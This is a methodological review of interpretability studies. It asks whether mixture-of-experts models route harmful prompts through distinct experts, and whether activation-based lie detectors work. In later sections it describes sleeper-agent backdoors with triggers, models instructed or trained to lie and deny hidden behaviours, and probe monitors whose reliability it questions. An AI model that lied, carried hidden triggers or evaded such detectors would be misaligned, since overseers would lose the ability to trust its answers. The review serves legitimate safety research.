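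## Harmful and benign prompts: do they use different experts?

If a mixture-of-experts model used separate experts for harmful requests, developers could monitor those experts for misuse, and attackers could try to disable them. Siddiky (2026), in *Safety-Oriented Routing Analysis of Mixtral MoE Under Benign and Harmful Prompts*, looked for such experts in Mixtral-8x7B-Instruct. The model has 32 layers with eight experts each, which gives 256 combinations of layer and expert, or cells, to compare. Each layer selects two experts per token. Siddiky concludes that harmful and benign prompts share most experts and that safety-related routing is subtle and distributed.

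The comparison uses 10 benign and 10 harmful prompts. Siddiky does not state their source, topics or lengths, and reports no significance tests or null baseline, such as shuffled labels or a comparison of two benign groups.

### Forty flagged experts

Siddiky gives each expert two scores per prompt. The activation score is the expert's share of its layer's routing events, so the eight scores in a layer add up to 1 and average 0.125. The gradient score measures how strongly the model's prediction loss responds to small changes in the router's weights for that expert.

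Siddiky averages each score over the ten prompts in a group and subtracts the benign average from the harmful one. An expert is harmful-leaning if its average activation score on harmful prompts is at least 0.08 and exceeds its benign average by at least 0.05. Benign-leaning experts meet the same rule with the groups swapped, and experts whose averages differ by less than 0.05 are "shared". For gradient scores, both thresholds are 0.0001.

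| Score | Shared | Benign-leaning | Harmful-leaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activation | 216 | 22 | 18 |
| Gradient | 245 | 6 | 5 |

Siddiky chose the thresholds after inspecting the scores, aiming to isolate a small set of experts with large differences. That choice partly explains why so few experts were flagged. The label "shared" is also loose, because it includes experts with a difference just under 0.05, which is about 40 percent of an expert's average share.

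The gradient threshold also favors later layers, because gradient scores are about 100 times larger in the last layer than in the first. In the first layer, the highest average score is 0.00005 for benign prompts and 0.00003 for harmful ones, so no expert there could reach the threshold of 0.0001. All ten gradient-flagged experts that Siddiky names are in the later part of the network. As with autoencoder features, dividing each difference by the standard deviation of its own shuffled differences would put the layers on the same scale.

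### How many experts chance would flag

If harmful and benign prompts did not differ, testing all 256 cells at the 5 percent level would still flag about 13 of them. In OLMoE, which has 1,024 cells, it would flag about 51. But Siddiky's cutoff of 0.05 is a difference in shares, not a significance level, so the number of cells it flags by chance depends on how much routing varies between prompts.

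Siddiky's published figures allow a rough estimate of this variation. In a single prompt, the busiest 153 cells handle 80 percent of the routing events on average. After averaging over ten prompts, it takes about 175 cells to reach 80 percent. The averages are more even because an expert that is unusually busy in one prompt is often not busy in the next. This increase implies that an expert's share in a single prompt has a standard deviation of about 0.054 to 0.061 around the group average, depending on whether the shares follow a normal or a more skewed distribution.

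The difference between two averages of ten prompts then has a standard deviation of 0.024 to 0.027. It would exceed 0.05 by chance in 4 to 7 percent of cells, or about 10 to 17 of the 256. Siddiky flagged 40, so these two sets of prompts probably do differ in some real way. But chance may account for a quarter to two fifths of the flagged experts, and we can't tell from the results which ones.

Repeatedly shuffling the harmful and benign labels on the 20 prompts, and applying the same rule each time, would show more reliably how often 40 or more cells would be flagged by chance. The split between 22 benign-leaning and 18 harmful-leaning experts is not evidence for or against a real difference, because the shares in a layer must add up to one. When one expert's share rises, the share of others must fall, even if all the differences are due to chance.

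The conclusion that safety-related routing is distributed needs the same check. Experts flagged by chance would also be scattered across layers, so we can't tell a distributed mechanism from noise by the scatter alone.

Siddiky also compares the ten highest-scoring cells in each group. The two lists share eight cells for gradient scores but only three for activation scores. Siddiky attributes the difference to activation being spread over more experts. But with noise of the size estimated above, two groups with identical true routing would share only about five of their top ten cells, which is not far above the observed three.

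In Mixtral, searching so many cells is a bigger risk than an inflated divergence. With ten prompts of 20 tokens per condition, the formula for several experts per token gives a JSD floor of 0.004 nats in each Mixtral layer, compared with 0.009 in OLMoE. Correlation between neighboring tokens would raise both floors.

### More prompts, fewer tokens

In *Decomposing Refusal Steering in Mixture-of-Experts Models*, Marbut, Wheeler and Olson (2026) used 200 harmful and 200 harmless prompts, 20 times as many as Siddiky used. They recorded routing only for the last five tokens of each prompt and counted only the expert with the highest router score. They subtracted each expert's frequency in the harmless set from its frequency in the harmful set.

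An advantage of measuring the end of the prompt is that the five tokens are probably identical in both sets, because every GPT-OSS-20B prompt ends with the same template markers. If they are, any difference in routing must come from the preceding text, as in the fixed-token comparisons of *Does the Same Token Mean the Same State?*.

In GPT-OSS and OLMoE, most experts had similar frequencies in both sets, while a few had large differences. Marbut and colleagues report no significance tests for these differences, but with the larger sample, noise is unlikely to explain the large ones. For an expert that ranks first for half the tokens in both sets, the difference would have a standard deviation of 5 percentage points even if all five tokens of a prompt always used the same expert. A difference of 20 points would remain significant after a Bonferroni correction for all 768 cells in GPT-OSS.

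Counting only the top expert makes the pattern look more concentrated than it is. GPT-OSS selects four of 32 experts per token, and the first has only 1.1 times the weight of the fourth, so a slight change in the activations can change which expert comes first even though the same four process the token. Marbut and colleagues repeated the count with all selected experts and calculated the entropy of the frequency differences, which is low when a few experts account for most of the differences. The table shows their results averaged over three system prompts, the instructions that precede the user's request.

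| Model | Entropy, top expert only | Entropy, all selected experts |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B | 1.48 | 2.04 |
| OLMoE | 2.05 | 2.95 |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 3.23 | 3.19 |

For GPT-OSS, entropy rises by 38 percent, and Marbut and colleagues conclude that the apparent concentration in a few "safety experts" largely disappears. Mixtral had few apparent safety experts under either method. Marbut and colleagues suggest that a model with only eight large experts per layer has to use each for many purposes. These results fit Siddiky's conclusion, but pure noise would also produce high entropy, because chance differences are spread over all the cells.

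### Comparing answers instead of prompts

In *Steering MoE LLMs via Expert (De)Activation*, Fayyaz, Modarressi and colleagues (2025) introduce SteerMoE, a method that first compares a refusal with an unsafe answer to the same harmful prompt. The unsafe answer comes from a public dataset. For each expert, they calculate the share of answer tokens routed to it in each condition. They call the difference between the two shares the risk difference.

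Using the same prompt in both conditions removes differences in topic, but the answers still differ in wording and length. The refusals come from a list of stock sentences such as "I'm sorry, but I can't assist with that." An expert that processes apologies would have a large risk difference even if it played no part in the decision to refuse.

The result could also depend on the particular wording of the refusals rather than on refusal in general, because a thousand pairs may contain only a dozen different refusals. More varied refusals would reduce this problem. Equally formulaic answers that are not refusals, such as polite requests for more detail, would be a useful control.

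The pooled token counts give long answers more weight than short ones. If one unsafe answer had 400 tokens and nine others had 40 each, the long answer would supply more than half the tokens. Calculating the shares for each answer and then averaging them would give every pair equal weight.

Zhang and colleagues compared refusals with compliant answers in a similar way and got a different result. In Qwen3-30B, the average per-token JSD between a refusal and a compliant answer to the same harmful request was 0.014, while the JSD between refusals of different requests was 0.35. In GPT-OSS, the values were 0.043 and 0.25. The topic of the request therefore seems to affect routing far more than whether the model refuses. This is surprising, because refusals tend to use the same words and routing depends strongly on the token. Zhang and colleagues don't report the number of pairs or a margin of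 error, so it is hard to judge how reliable the comparison is.

### How much overlap is normal

Some studies report the percentage of experts that two texts share, which is easy to misread without a baseline. Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick examined routing for solutions that 60 models wrote to 30 competition mathematics questions. For each solution, they took the smallest set of experts that handled 80 percent of the routing events. They defined the overlap between two solutions as the number of experts in both sets divided by the number in at least one.

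Solutions to the same question by different models had an expert overlap of about 60 percent, no higher than solutions to different questions by the same model. The overlap was much higher only when both the question and the model were the same. A text's author can therefore affect routing as much as its topic, which matters if harmful and benign prompts come from different datasets.

An overlap of 60 percent may also be close to chance. If each set contains a fraction q of a layer's experts and the sets are unrelated, the expected overlap is about

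overlap by chance ≈ q/(2 − q)

If it takes three quarters of a model's experts to handle 80 percent of the events, the formula gives an overlap of 60 percent for unrelated routing. If it takes half of them, the formula gives 33 percent. A finding that harmful and benign prompts share 60 percent of their experts could therefore mean unrelated routing in the first model and similar routing in the second. Researchers also need to measure the overlap between two groups of benign prompts from different sources.

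The divergence between prompt and answer that Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick found in gpt-oss-20b is also hard to predict. In Ling-mini, pairs of prompts used nearly the same experts, but their answers sometimes diverged sharply and sometimes did not. Siddiky's comparison of prompts is therefore weak evidence of which experts the model uses while it refuses or complies.

### Topic, wording and length

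Harmful prompts usually differ from benign ones in topic and vocabulary, and often in length. How much their routing differs depends heavily on which benign prompts a researcher chooses, as these average JSDs from Zhang and colleagues show.

| Comparison | JSD |
|---|---|
| Harmful requests and matched benign rewrites | 0.10 |
| Random pairs of benign rewrites | 0.23 |
| Random pairs of harmful requests | 0.24 |
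| Coding and translation requests | 0.41 |
| Harmful and coding requests | 0.52 |
| Harmful and translation requests | 0.71 |

(The last value is above ln 2, so the scale is presumably bits.) The translation requests differ so much from everything else because they involve Cherokee. Using them as the benign condition would give a difference seven times as large as using matched rewrites. Most of that difference would be unrelated to harm, since two benign tasks already differ by 0.41.

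Vocabulary alone is often enough to separate harmful from benign prompts in the usual datasets. In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) trained probes on activations from dense models to distinguish the two, and the probes were more than 98 percent accurate. A classifier that only counted words and short phrases was 84 to 100 percent accurate, and usually above 95 percent.

They then had GPT-4o replace the harmful content of each prompt with something harmless while keeping its structure, for example changing a request about making a bomb into one about bread. The probes still classified 63 to 92 percent of these harmless prompts as harmful. When GPT-4o also changed the phrasing, the probes correctly classified 83 to 100 percent as benign. They wrongly flagged 40 to 80 percent of harmless questions with alarming words, such as how to "kill" a Python process.

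Wang, Wei and colleagues conclude that the probes learn superficial patterns instead of harmfulness. Their results support this for the probes they trained, but don't show that the activations encode only superficial patterns. The training data contained no harmless prompts in the style of the harmful ones, so training did not penalize the probes for relying on style. Training a new probe on harmful prompts and harmless rewrites of them would test whether the activations also contain information about harm. The same stylistic differences could also affect which experts the model uses.

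Prompt length affects the statistics even when routing does not depend on it. Siddiky reports that in the last eight layers, harmful prompts use an effective 7.09 experts and benign prompts 6.80. These values are exponentials of the entropy, so the entropies differ by 0.042 nats. If the benign prompts averaged 10 tokens and the harmful ones 20, the plug-in bias would create a difference of about 0.008 nats with independent tokens and more with correlated ones. Length might explain part of the result but probably not all of it. Benign prompts also have higher gradient scores. This could mean they are shorter, because a gradient averaged over fewer tokens is noisier and tends to be larger.

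### What matching leaves

Filtering the prompts can reduce differences in vocabulary. *Which Words a Model Fears* (2026) describes a filter that starts with 161,430 harmful prompts. Each round trains a word-based classifier to separate them from benign prompts, then keeps the half of the harmful prompts that the classifier separates least well. The filter is meant to leave harmful prompts that cannot be identified by word frequency.

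The prompts that remain after filtering are unusual, so results for them may not hold for ordinary harmful requests. Some may be benign prompts that were mislabeled as harmful in the original dataset, since mislabeled prompts are more likely to pass the filter. Word counts also don't capture word order or differences in meaning that don't depend on particular words.

Matched rewrites provide closer control. Zhang and colleagues rewrote harmful requests as benign ones with the same topic, type of request and sentence structure, for instance by changing "destroy" to "create" in a request about a family's happiness. But in the word-replacement test by Olson and colleagues, routing changed less when the new word had the same meaning as the old one than when it had a different meaning, in all six models, including Mixtral-8x7B. A difference in routing between "destroy" and "create" is therefore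 expected even if the model does not process harm separately.

Some of the rewrites also change the topic. One turns a request about deceiving a boss into one about getting a good job, and another changes an affair with a married woman to courting a single woman. So the JSD of 0.10 combines the effects of harm, wording and remaining differences in topic.

The two prompts in a carefully constructed pair can still differ in length. *Disambiguating Moral Circuits and Moral Features in Language Models* (2026) reports that in an early set of prompts, the two versions had the same number of tokens in 64 percent of moral pairs but in only 15 percent of pairs about other norms, such as etiquette. The edits averaged 4.2 tokens in the moral pairs and 7.7 in the others. If activations differ more for one kind of pair, larger edits could be the reason.

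Control edits would address both problems. For each harmful request, a researcher could write a benign version and a second harmful version, changing the same number of words in each. If the benign version changes the routing no more than the second harmful version does, the difference is not evidence that harmfulness affects routing.

### From expert use to causal importance

An expert that the model uses more for harmful prompts may still have no influence on whether it refuses. Siddiky tested this by suppressing the five most benign-leaning cells while Mixtral answered 100 harmful prompts. Refusals fell from 24 to 14 with cells chosen by activation score, and from 34 to 22 with cells chosen by gradient score.

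The first result is weak evidence. Eighteen prompts changed from refusal to compliance and eight changed the other way, and a split at least this uneven would occur by chance about 8 percent of the time. In the second experiment the numbers were 15 and 3, and a split at least that uneven would occur by chance less than 1 percent of the time. The unmodified model's refusal count also differed by ten between the two runs, which is as large as the first effect. Siddiky did not suppress five other cells for comparison, so the drop in refusals might come from general damage to the model rather than from suppressing these particular experts.

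Engmann and colleagues tested whether routing statistics predict an expert's causal importance, using 60 combinations of statistic, layer and model. In each, they removed the active expert that ranked highest on the statistic at a given token, then the one that ranked lowest, and compared the increases in prediction loss. They found no statistic that reliably predicts causal importance.

Engmann and colleagues report effects below d = 0.17 in their conference abstract but below 0.23 in the full paper, where the largest value is 0.22. That value is for the variability of an expert's activations in the last layer of Qwen1.5-MoE. It passed the corrected threshold on a t-test but not on a rank-based test, and they required both.

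They interpret the mix of positive and negative effects as evidence of no relationship. However, 44 of the 60 effects are positive, when about 30 would be expected by chance. For the size of an expert's output, 14 of 15 are positive, with an average d of 0.06. Some of these statistics may therefore be weakly related to importance, with effects too small to detect in individual tests on samples of 200 token positions. For how often an expert is used, the statistic closest to Siddiky's activation score, the average d is 0.03, or about 1.7 standard errors above zero if the tests are independent.

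The audit shows that researchers cannot assume an expert is important just because the router selects it often. It does not show whether harmful-leaning experts affect refusals, because it measured prediction loss on Wikipedia text and ranked experts by their overall use, not by the difference between two kinds of prompt. Engmann and colleagues also leave open whether their result applies to models like Mixtral, where each token uses a quarter of the experts.

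### A design that could support the claim

A convincing study would start with matched pairs of harmful and benign requests, equal in length, from many topics. It would add the control edits described above and measure routing at the same template tokens after every request. It would calculate each expert's share separately for each prompt, so that the pair is the unit of analysis. Swapping labels within pairs and taking the maximum over all cells would then give corrected p-values.

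The number of pairs depends on the smallest effect the study should detect. If d is the average paired difference in an expert's share divided by its standard deviation, the number needed is approximately

m ≈ ((z₁ + z₂)/d)² + z₁²/2

Here z₁ is the significance cutoff, measured in standard errors, and z₂ is 0.84, which gives an 80 percent chance of detecting the effect. For one expert chosen in advance, z₁ is 1.96. A Bonferroni correction raises z₁ to 3.73 for Mixtral's 256 cells and 4.06 for OLMoE's 1,024.

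| Effect size (d) | One expert | Mixtral, 256 cells | OLMoE, 1,024 cells |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 34 | 91 | 105 |
| 0.3 | 90 | 239 | 276 |
| 0.2 | 199 | 529 | 610 |

Searching four times as many cells increases the required number of pairs by only about 15 percent, while detecting an effect of 0.2 instead of 0.3 more than doubles it. If the cells are correlated, using the maximum statistic instead of Bonferroni would somewhat reduce the number of pairs required.

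Siddiky's figures give an estimated standard deviation of 0.057 for a single prompt's expert share. With that variation, detecting a difference of 0.025 in any of Mixtral's cells takes about 225 pairs of prompts if matching does not reduce the variation at all, and about 115 if the shares within a pair have a correlation of 0.5. With ten unmatched prompts per group, as in Siddiky's study, the true difference would have to be at least 0.12, nearly an expert's entire average share, for an 80 percent chance of detection after correction.

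Comparing the harmful-to-benign edits with the control edits requires about twice as many pairs of each kind, because both averages contain sampling error. For an effect of 0.3 in Mixtral, that is roughly 480 pairs of each kind.

Calling an expert shared also requires evidence. The researcher should decide beforehand how small a difference counts as negligible, such as 0.03, and require the expert's whole confidence interval to lie within that distance of zero. With 230 pairs and no benefit from matching, intervals that hold for all 256 cells at once would extend about 0.02 on each side of the estimate. Experts with estimates within 0.01 of zero would then qualify.

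The experts selected this way need a second test on new pairs, since *Disambiguating Moral Circuits and Moral Features in Language Models* warns that effects measured on the pairs used for selection are inflated. To test whether these experts contribute to refusals, the researcher would suppress them on further harmful prompts and compare the drop in refusals with the drop after suppressing other experts from the same layers that are used equally often. If a quarter of the prompts change between refusal and compliance, as in Siddiky's first experiment, detecting a difference of ten percentage points takes about 200 prompts.

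## Honest and deceptive answers: small paired experiments

No published study appears to compare how a mixture-of-experts model routes honest and deceptive answers. The nearest work, such as Siddiky's study, compares harmful and benign prompts. Research on deception mostly uses dense activations, and comparisons of these also have finite-sample errors.

*Rift* (Nyoma, 2026) describes a score that identified the lie in every pair of honest and deceptive answers from five small models. Each experiment has only 11 to 40 pairs, and the two answers in a pair follow different prompts.

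### Residual rank

For each layer, Nyoma puts the activations of a text's L tokens into a matrix with one row per token. A singular value decomposition splits this matrix into perpendicular directions, and the singular values σ₁ ≥ σ₂ ≥ ... measure how much each direction contributes. Residual rank is the share that lies outside the eight largest:

residual rank = 1 − (σ₁ + ... + σ₈) / (σ₁ + σ₂ + ...)

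The final score is the average over layers. The idea is that a model has to represent both the true answer and the false one while it lies, so its activations need more directions.

Residual rank also depends on length, because L tokens give L vectors, which can span at most L directions. It is zero for eight tokens or fewer. If all the vectors were equally long and pointed in unrelated directions, it would be about 1 − 8/L, or 0.33 for 12 tokens and 0.67 for 24.

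Real activations give lower values because they share a large component. The code published on Harmonic Labs' model page *Rift* (2026) does not subtract the average activation first, so the largest singular value mostly reflects this shared component and any dominant dimensions. If the shared component changes in size, the score changes even if the tokens vary as much as before.

### A trigger that only the lies contain

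Nyoma first fine-tuned GPT-2 to be a sleeper agent, which answers factual questions correctly except when the prompt contains a trigger, when it answers incorrectly. A second model, the "naive liar", learned only the wrong answers and needs no trigger. Because both models give the same wrong answers, Nyoma attributes the difference between them to a conflict with known facts. The table shows the average residual rank.

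| Model | Honest, no trigger | Lie, with trigger | Naive liar, no trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 0.076 | 0.165 | 0.077 |
| GPT-2 medium | 0.082 | 0.178 | 0.078 |

The lies score more than twice as high as either other condition, but they are also the only prompts with a trigger, which makes them longer. The two conditions without a trigger have nearly the same score, which is consistent with the trigger causing the difference.

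A few extra tokens can raise the score substantially in prompts this short. In GPT-2, "Q: What is the capital of France? A:" has 11 tokens. Suppose the largest singular value is 29 times each of the other ten. Residual rank is then 3/39 = 0.077, the same as for the naive liar. If each trigger token adds one more of the smaller singular values, three tokens raise the score to 6/42 = 0.143 and four raise it to 7/43 = 0.163. Real singular values are not this regular, but a short trigger could produce most of the doubling. Giving the naive liar the same trigger would test this.

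Triggers can also stand out for reasons unrelated to deception. Anthropic's *probes catch sleeper agents* reports that, in its own sleeper agents, whether a prompt will set off the bad behavior can be seen very clearly in the activations, and suggests that this may be partly due to how the trigger was trained into the models.

It is also uncertain whether the GPT-2 sleeper agent lies at all. Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) point out in *Did you lie?* that a fine-tuned model may only have learned to connect an input with an output. They examined seven families of models that other researchers had trained to have hidden behaviors. In most of these families, they found limited evidence that the models held the beliefs they were supposed to be lying about.

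### Eighteen out of eighteen

Nyoma then tested three chat models without fine-tuning them. The honest prompts ask a plain question, while the lie prompts set up a story in which the real-world answer is wrong and tell the model to stay in character. Nyoma kept only the facts that the model got right when asked plainly and wrong in the role-play, which left 18 of 30 facts for the smallest model.

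| Model | Honest | Lie | Pairs in which the lie scored higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.160 | 0.227 | 18 of 18 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.198 | 0.279 | 40 of 40 |
| Phi-3-mini | 0.117 | 0.300 | 34 of 34 |

If both answers in a pair were equally likely to score higher, a result of 18 out of 18 would have a probability of 1/2¹⁸, or about 4 in a million. Nyoma's p-value for Phi-3, 6 × 10⁻¹¹, is likewise 1/2³⁴. When every pair agrees, this kind of p-value depends only on the number of pairs.

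The result therefore cannot be explained by chance differences between facts, but it could be explained by differences between the prompts. All the lies share one template and all the honest answers share another, so any effect of the template appears in every pair. Adding more facts would not show whether the result holds for other instructions to lie, because the unit of analysis for that claim is the instruction, and this experiment has only one.

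*One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026), a study of probes trained with contrasting honest and deceptive instructions, attributes 70.6 percent of the variation in the probes' performance to the choice of instruction pair.

The lie prompts are also longer than the honest ones, averaging 73 tokens versus 43 in a later experiment with Qwen2.5-1.5B. Always picking the longer prompt would presumably also have identified the lie in all 18, 40 and 34 pairs.

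### Padding the honest prompts

Nyoma tested the effect of prompt length in Qwen2.5-1.5B, using 20 geographical facts, by adding repeated "Note:" tokens to the honest prompts until they were as long as the lie prompts. The lies still scored higher in all 20 pairs. Nyoma concludes that the difference is due to deception, not length.

However, the padding raised the honest score from 0.160 to 0.179, closing about a quarter of the gap to the lies, which scored about 0.238. The padding test probably also understates the effect of length, because repeated tokens tend to have similar activations and so add fewer new directions than an instruction made of many different words. A better control would be a role-play instruction of the same length that asks for the true answer.

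The separation was most complete in Phi-3, where every lie scored higher than every honest answer. The AUC (area under the curve) is the chance that a randomly chosen lie scores higher than a randomly chosen honest answer, so it was 1 for Phi-3. An AUC of 0.5 is chance level, and 0 means that every honest answer scores higher than every lie.

Nyoma reports no length control for Phi-3's residual rank. In a related test, a probe trained on Qwen separated Phi-3's lies from its honest answers with an AUC of 0.96, but padding the honest prompts lowered the AUC to nearly 0. Phi-3's activations are evidently very sensitive to added text, which makes the missing control more important. Nyoma describes the role of length in the probe's transfer from Qwen to Phi-3 as unresolved.

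### Uncertainty and a bluffing game

A model may also be less certain when it lies. To test this, Nyoma measured hallucinations, which are false answers to questions the model cannot answer correctly. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, hallucinations had a higher residual rank than honest answers (0.208 against 0.176), so residual rank partly reflects uncertainty or some other difference between the questions. In Phi-3, hallucinations averaged 0.198, and every lie had a higher residual rank than every hallucination. Uncertainty alone is therefore unlikely to explain the Phi-3 result, but only the lies followed an instruction to lie.

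Comparing answers about the same fact removes differences in how hard the questions are, but it may not remove the problem entirely, as Nyoma says it does. A model that is confident about the capital of France may still be unsure what to answer in a story where Paris is wrong, so the role-play can create uncertainty.

A bluffing game provides a closer comparison. Under the lie prompt, the model must make the user believe something false to win, and it can invent the false answer. Under the honest prompt, it must help a teammate. The two prompts are nearly the same length, yet the lie scored higher in all 24 pairs for Qwen2.5-7B and all 11 for Phi-3. This is the strongest evidence that length alone doesn't explain the difference, although the prompts still differ in their instructions.

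Phi-3's 11 pairs came from 35 facts. The other 24 facts include any for which the model knew the answer and gave it despite the instruction to bluff. Those answers would be a useful control, because if they scored as high as the lies, the score would reflect the instruction rather than lying.

Adding an instruction to hide the lie raised the score, but Nyoma notes that the instruction also made the prompt longer. The result shows that one prompt for concealment failed, but not that a model trained to avoid detection would fail.

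Nyoma acknowledges several other limits. The models have at most 7 billion parameters, they lie because they are told to, and social pressure without a role-play produced a false answer for only one of 27 known facts.

There is little evidence of a causal role either. Nyoma steered Qwen2.5-1.5B along the average difference between its activations for lies and honest answers. Adding this direction never produced a plausible false answer on eight facts, and subtracting it never restored the truth. Zero successes in eight trials is still consistent with a true success rate of up to about 31 percent. Strong steering produced fiction-like answers, such as "Harmony" for Mercury, which suggests that the direction partly represents the story format.

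### Distances between averages

A difference between two average activations is also inflated by sampling error. Suppose each condition has a true average, and activations vary around it with variance σᵢ² in dimension i. The averages of n honest and m deceptive prompts then differ by chance, with variance σᵢ²(1/n + 1/m) in that dimension. Squared distance adds up the squared differences over all dimensions, so

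average squared distance = true squared distance + (Σ σᵢ²)(1/n + 1/m)

With 4,096 independent dimensions of variance 1 and 20 prompts per condition, sampling error adds 4,096 × (1/20 + 1/20) ≈ 410 to the expected squared distance between the two sample averages. Two identical conditions would therefore have sample averages about √410 ≈ 20 apart. For comparison, a typical activation vector has length √4,096 = 64 if the true average is zero. Almost every repetition of the experiment would give a distance between 19.8 and 20.7, so the error would look like a reproducible difference between the conditions.

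The dimensions of real activations are correlated. This doesn't change the average squared distance, because the total variance is the same, but it makes the squared distance vary more between experiments. The standard deviation of the squared distance is its average times √(2/participation ratio). With a participation ratio of 43, as in OLMo-3-7B, the standard deviation is about 88, compared with 9 for independent dimensions.

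Neuroscientists have the same problem with patterns of brain activity. Diedrichsen, Provost and Zareamoghaddam (2016), in *On the distribution of cross-validated Mahalanobis distances*, point out that estimated distances are above zero even when the true distance is zero, and that they grow with the noise. A difference in estimated distance between two brain regions or two people can therefore come from a difference in noise. The same applies to a model's layers, whose activations differ in variance. *Comparing representational geometries using whitened unbiased-distance-matrix similarity* (2020) explains, however, that if every comparison has the same noise, the bias is constant and does not change the order of the distances.

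The bias comes from multiplying a noisy difference by itself. Cross-validation avoids this by splitting the data into two halves, A and B, and multiplying the difference in one by the difference in the other:

corrected squared distance = (x_A − y_A) · (x_B − y_B)

Here x and y are the average activations in the two conditions. The noise in the two halves is independent, so the product of the two noise terms averages zero. In the example, the corrected value for identical conditions averages 0, with a standard deviation of 12.8.

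Caplette and Lippé (2026) use the data more fully in *Improved cross-validated distances for multivariate pattern analysis*. They average all four squared distances between the conditions' halves and subtract the average squared distance between halves of the same condition. This lowers the standard deviation to 11.1. Using single prompts instead of halves lowers it to about 9.2.

These more precise versions assume that the noise in the two conditions is unrelated, which is false for paired prompts. An honest and a deceptive answer about France share the effect of the topic, which makes them more alike than answers about different facts and biases the corrected distance downward. The simple split remains unbiased if both answers about a fact go into the same half.

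Sampling error also changes the direction between the averages. In the example, the cosine similarity between the estimated and true directions is about 0.24 if the true distance is 5, and about 0.70 if it is 20. Steering along a direction estimated from few prompts can therefore fail even if steering along the true direction would have an effect. Pairing reduces this error to the extent that the two activations in a pair vary together.

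### Separating forty points in 4,096 dimensions

High dimensions also make it easy to separate two conditions perfectly. A linear probe computes w · x + b for each activation vector x and classifies it by the sign. With d dimensions, the probe has d + 1 adjustable numbers. If the points are in general position (no three on a line, no four on a plane, and so on), fitting up to d + 1 of them involves no more equations than unknowns, so the probe can match any labels, including random ones. With 4,096 dimensions, it can fit every possible labeling of up to 4,097 prompts and half of all possible labelings of 8,194.

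Linear classifiers often separate their training data perfectly. *RAPTOR* (2026) tested six datasets in 28 layers each and found that a linear classifier could do this in 152 of 168 cases. The probes may still have learned something, but only accuracy on held-out data can show what they learned.

*To See or To Please* (2026) gives an example from models that process images and text. The researchers trained probes on 1,000 activations with randomly assigned labels, and held-out accuracy averaged 48 to 49 percent across the layers of three models. The same kind of probe distinguished activations with an image from those without one at least 99 percent of the time in its best layer.

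Testing a probe on held-out data rules out chance separation but not a confound that the held-out data share. Nyoma trained probes on honest answers and lies about 12 facts in one subject, such as geography, and tested them on 12 facts in another. All six combinations of training and test subject had an AUC of 1. A random ranking would put all 12 lies above all 12 honest answers only about once in 2.7 million attempts. However, every subject used the same two templates, and Nyoma acknowledges that the probes may have learned those instead.

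*Excess Separability* (2026) therefore recommends two controls when a probe compares two sets of text: random labels, and the best classifier that uses only surface differences between the sets. Here even a classifier based on length would probably have reached an AUC of 1.

Testing probes on a different kind of lie is more informative. Nyoma trained probes on role-play lies and tested them on the bluffing game, and vice versa. To compare models with different dimensions, Nyoma represented each activation by its cosine similarities to the activations for 48 neutral prompts. When both the model and the kind of lie changed, the AUC averaged 0.82. This is well above chance and harder to attribute to one template, although the prompts for both kinds of lie ask for a false answer.

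### The same prompt for both answers

Placing true and false answers after the same prompt removes the instruction as a confound. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues, 2026) used this design with 8,916 answers from three models. The models answered the same questions either as ordinary assistants or as characters with false beliefs, such as a flat-earther or a medieval physician. The researchers counted a statement as a lie if it contradicted what the ordinary assistant consistently says.

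In their first test, true answers followed the assistant prompt and false ones followed the character prompt, much as in Nyoma's role-play. In the second, both answers followed the character prompt. The table shows the AUC of several linear probes on Llama 3.3 70B.

| What the probe was trained on | Different prompts | Same prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Facts after honest or dishonest instructions | 0.86 | 0.44 |
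| Replies to "Did you lie?" after such instructions | 0.90 | 0.33 |
| Honest and dishonest answers to the same prompt | 0.91 | 0.90 |
| True and false statements in a chat | 0.90 | 0.89 |
| The same, plus questions with an instruction to answer falsely | 0.98 | 0.98 |

The two probes that fell below chance were trained on data in which the instructions revealed the label. Probes trained on data without this problem performed much better.

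Whether an answer follows instructions is another confound. In a separate test, the correct answer broke a formatting rule and the wrong answer followed it. For example, when the model was asked for 7 + 6 in square brackets, its answer was either "(13)" or "[11]". All but one of the earlier probes had an AUC below 0.4, so they tended to give the wrong answer the higher truthfulness score. The exception had failed the first character test. The new probe in the last row had an AUC of 1.0, but von Klinski and colleagues had designed its training data to remove this confound, so its result on the characters is more informative.

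Residual rank would have difficulty passing the same-prompt test. A token's activations depend only on the text up to and including that token, so the prompt's activations are the same whichever answer follows. If a 73-token prompt is followed by either "Paris" or "Lyon" as a single token, the two activation matrices share 73 of their 74 rows, and their scores must be almost equal. Residual rank over the whole text therefore mostly measures the prompt. Computing it over the answer alone would not help if the answer has eight tokens or fewer, because the score would be zero.

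*The Truth Was Never Gone* (Jayabahu, 2026) shows how a probe can learn the wrong property even with perfect labels. In a simple game, a model reads a secret bit and should report it truthfully to an ally and falsely to a rival. The true bit and the required answer are the same when the listener is an ally, so a probe trained only on those cases cannot distinguish the two.

A version of Gemma-2-9B was trained to lie to rivals about a secret bit. When the model spoke to rivals, a probe trained only on allies had an AUC of 0.006 for the true bit. It ranked almost every case backward, as a probe for the required answer would. A probe trained on both allies and rivals had an AUC of 1.0 on the same held-out activations. The true bit was therefore still readable, and the first probe's failure doesn't show that the model had stopped representing it. However, the second probe had about twice as much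 training data, and because the prompt states the secret bit, the probe may only have read a copy of it.

### Probes tested on thousands of answers

Larger studies use more varied lies, and their results are less uniform than Nyoma's. In *Caught in the Act*, Boxo, Yoo and colleagues (2025) trained probes to distinguish deceptive from honest arguments for answers to factual questions. Accuracy was at chance for models with 1.5 billion parameters, 70 to 80 percent for those above 7 billion, and over 90 percent for versions trained to reason. Nyoma's perfect scores at 1.5 billion parameters may therefore reflect an easier comparison.

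Cooney and colleagues tested four lie detectors on 31 models with about 5,000 answers, using 64 instructions to lie and 64 to be honest. They tuned the detectors on separate instructions and questions to test whether detection works across instructions as well as facts. They then trained models to have hidden behaviors, such as fabricating citations, and to deny them. To check that these models were lying, they kept only cases where the model's written reasoning mentioned the hidden behavior.

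The next table shows median balanced accuracy for the three detectors that do not read this reasoning. Balanced accuracy is the average of the accuracy on lies and the accuracy on honest answers.

| Detector | Lies on instruction | Trained lies |
|---|---|---|
| Probe trained with contrasting instructions | 0.85 | 0.52 |
| Probe on the reply to "Did you lie?" | 0.81 | 0.65 |
| Classifier using replies to unrelated questions | 0.85 | 0.50 |

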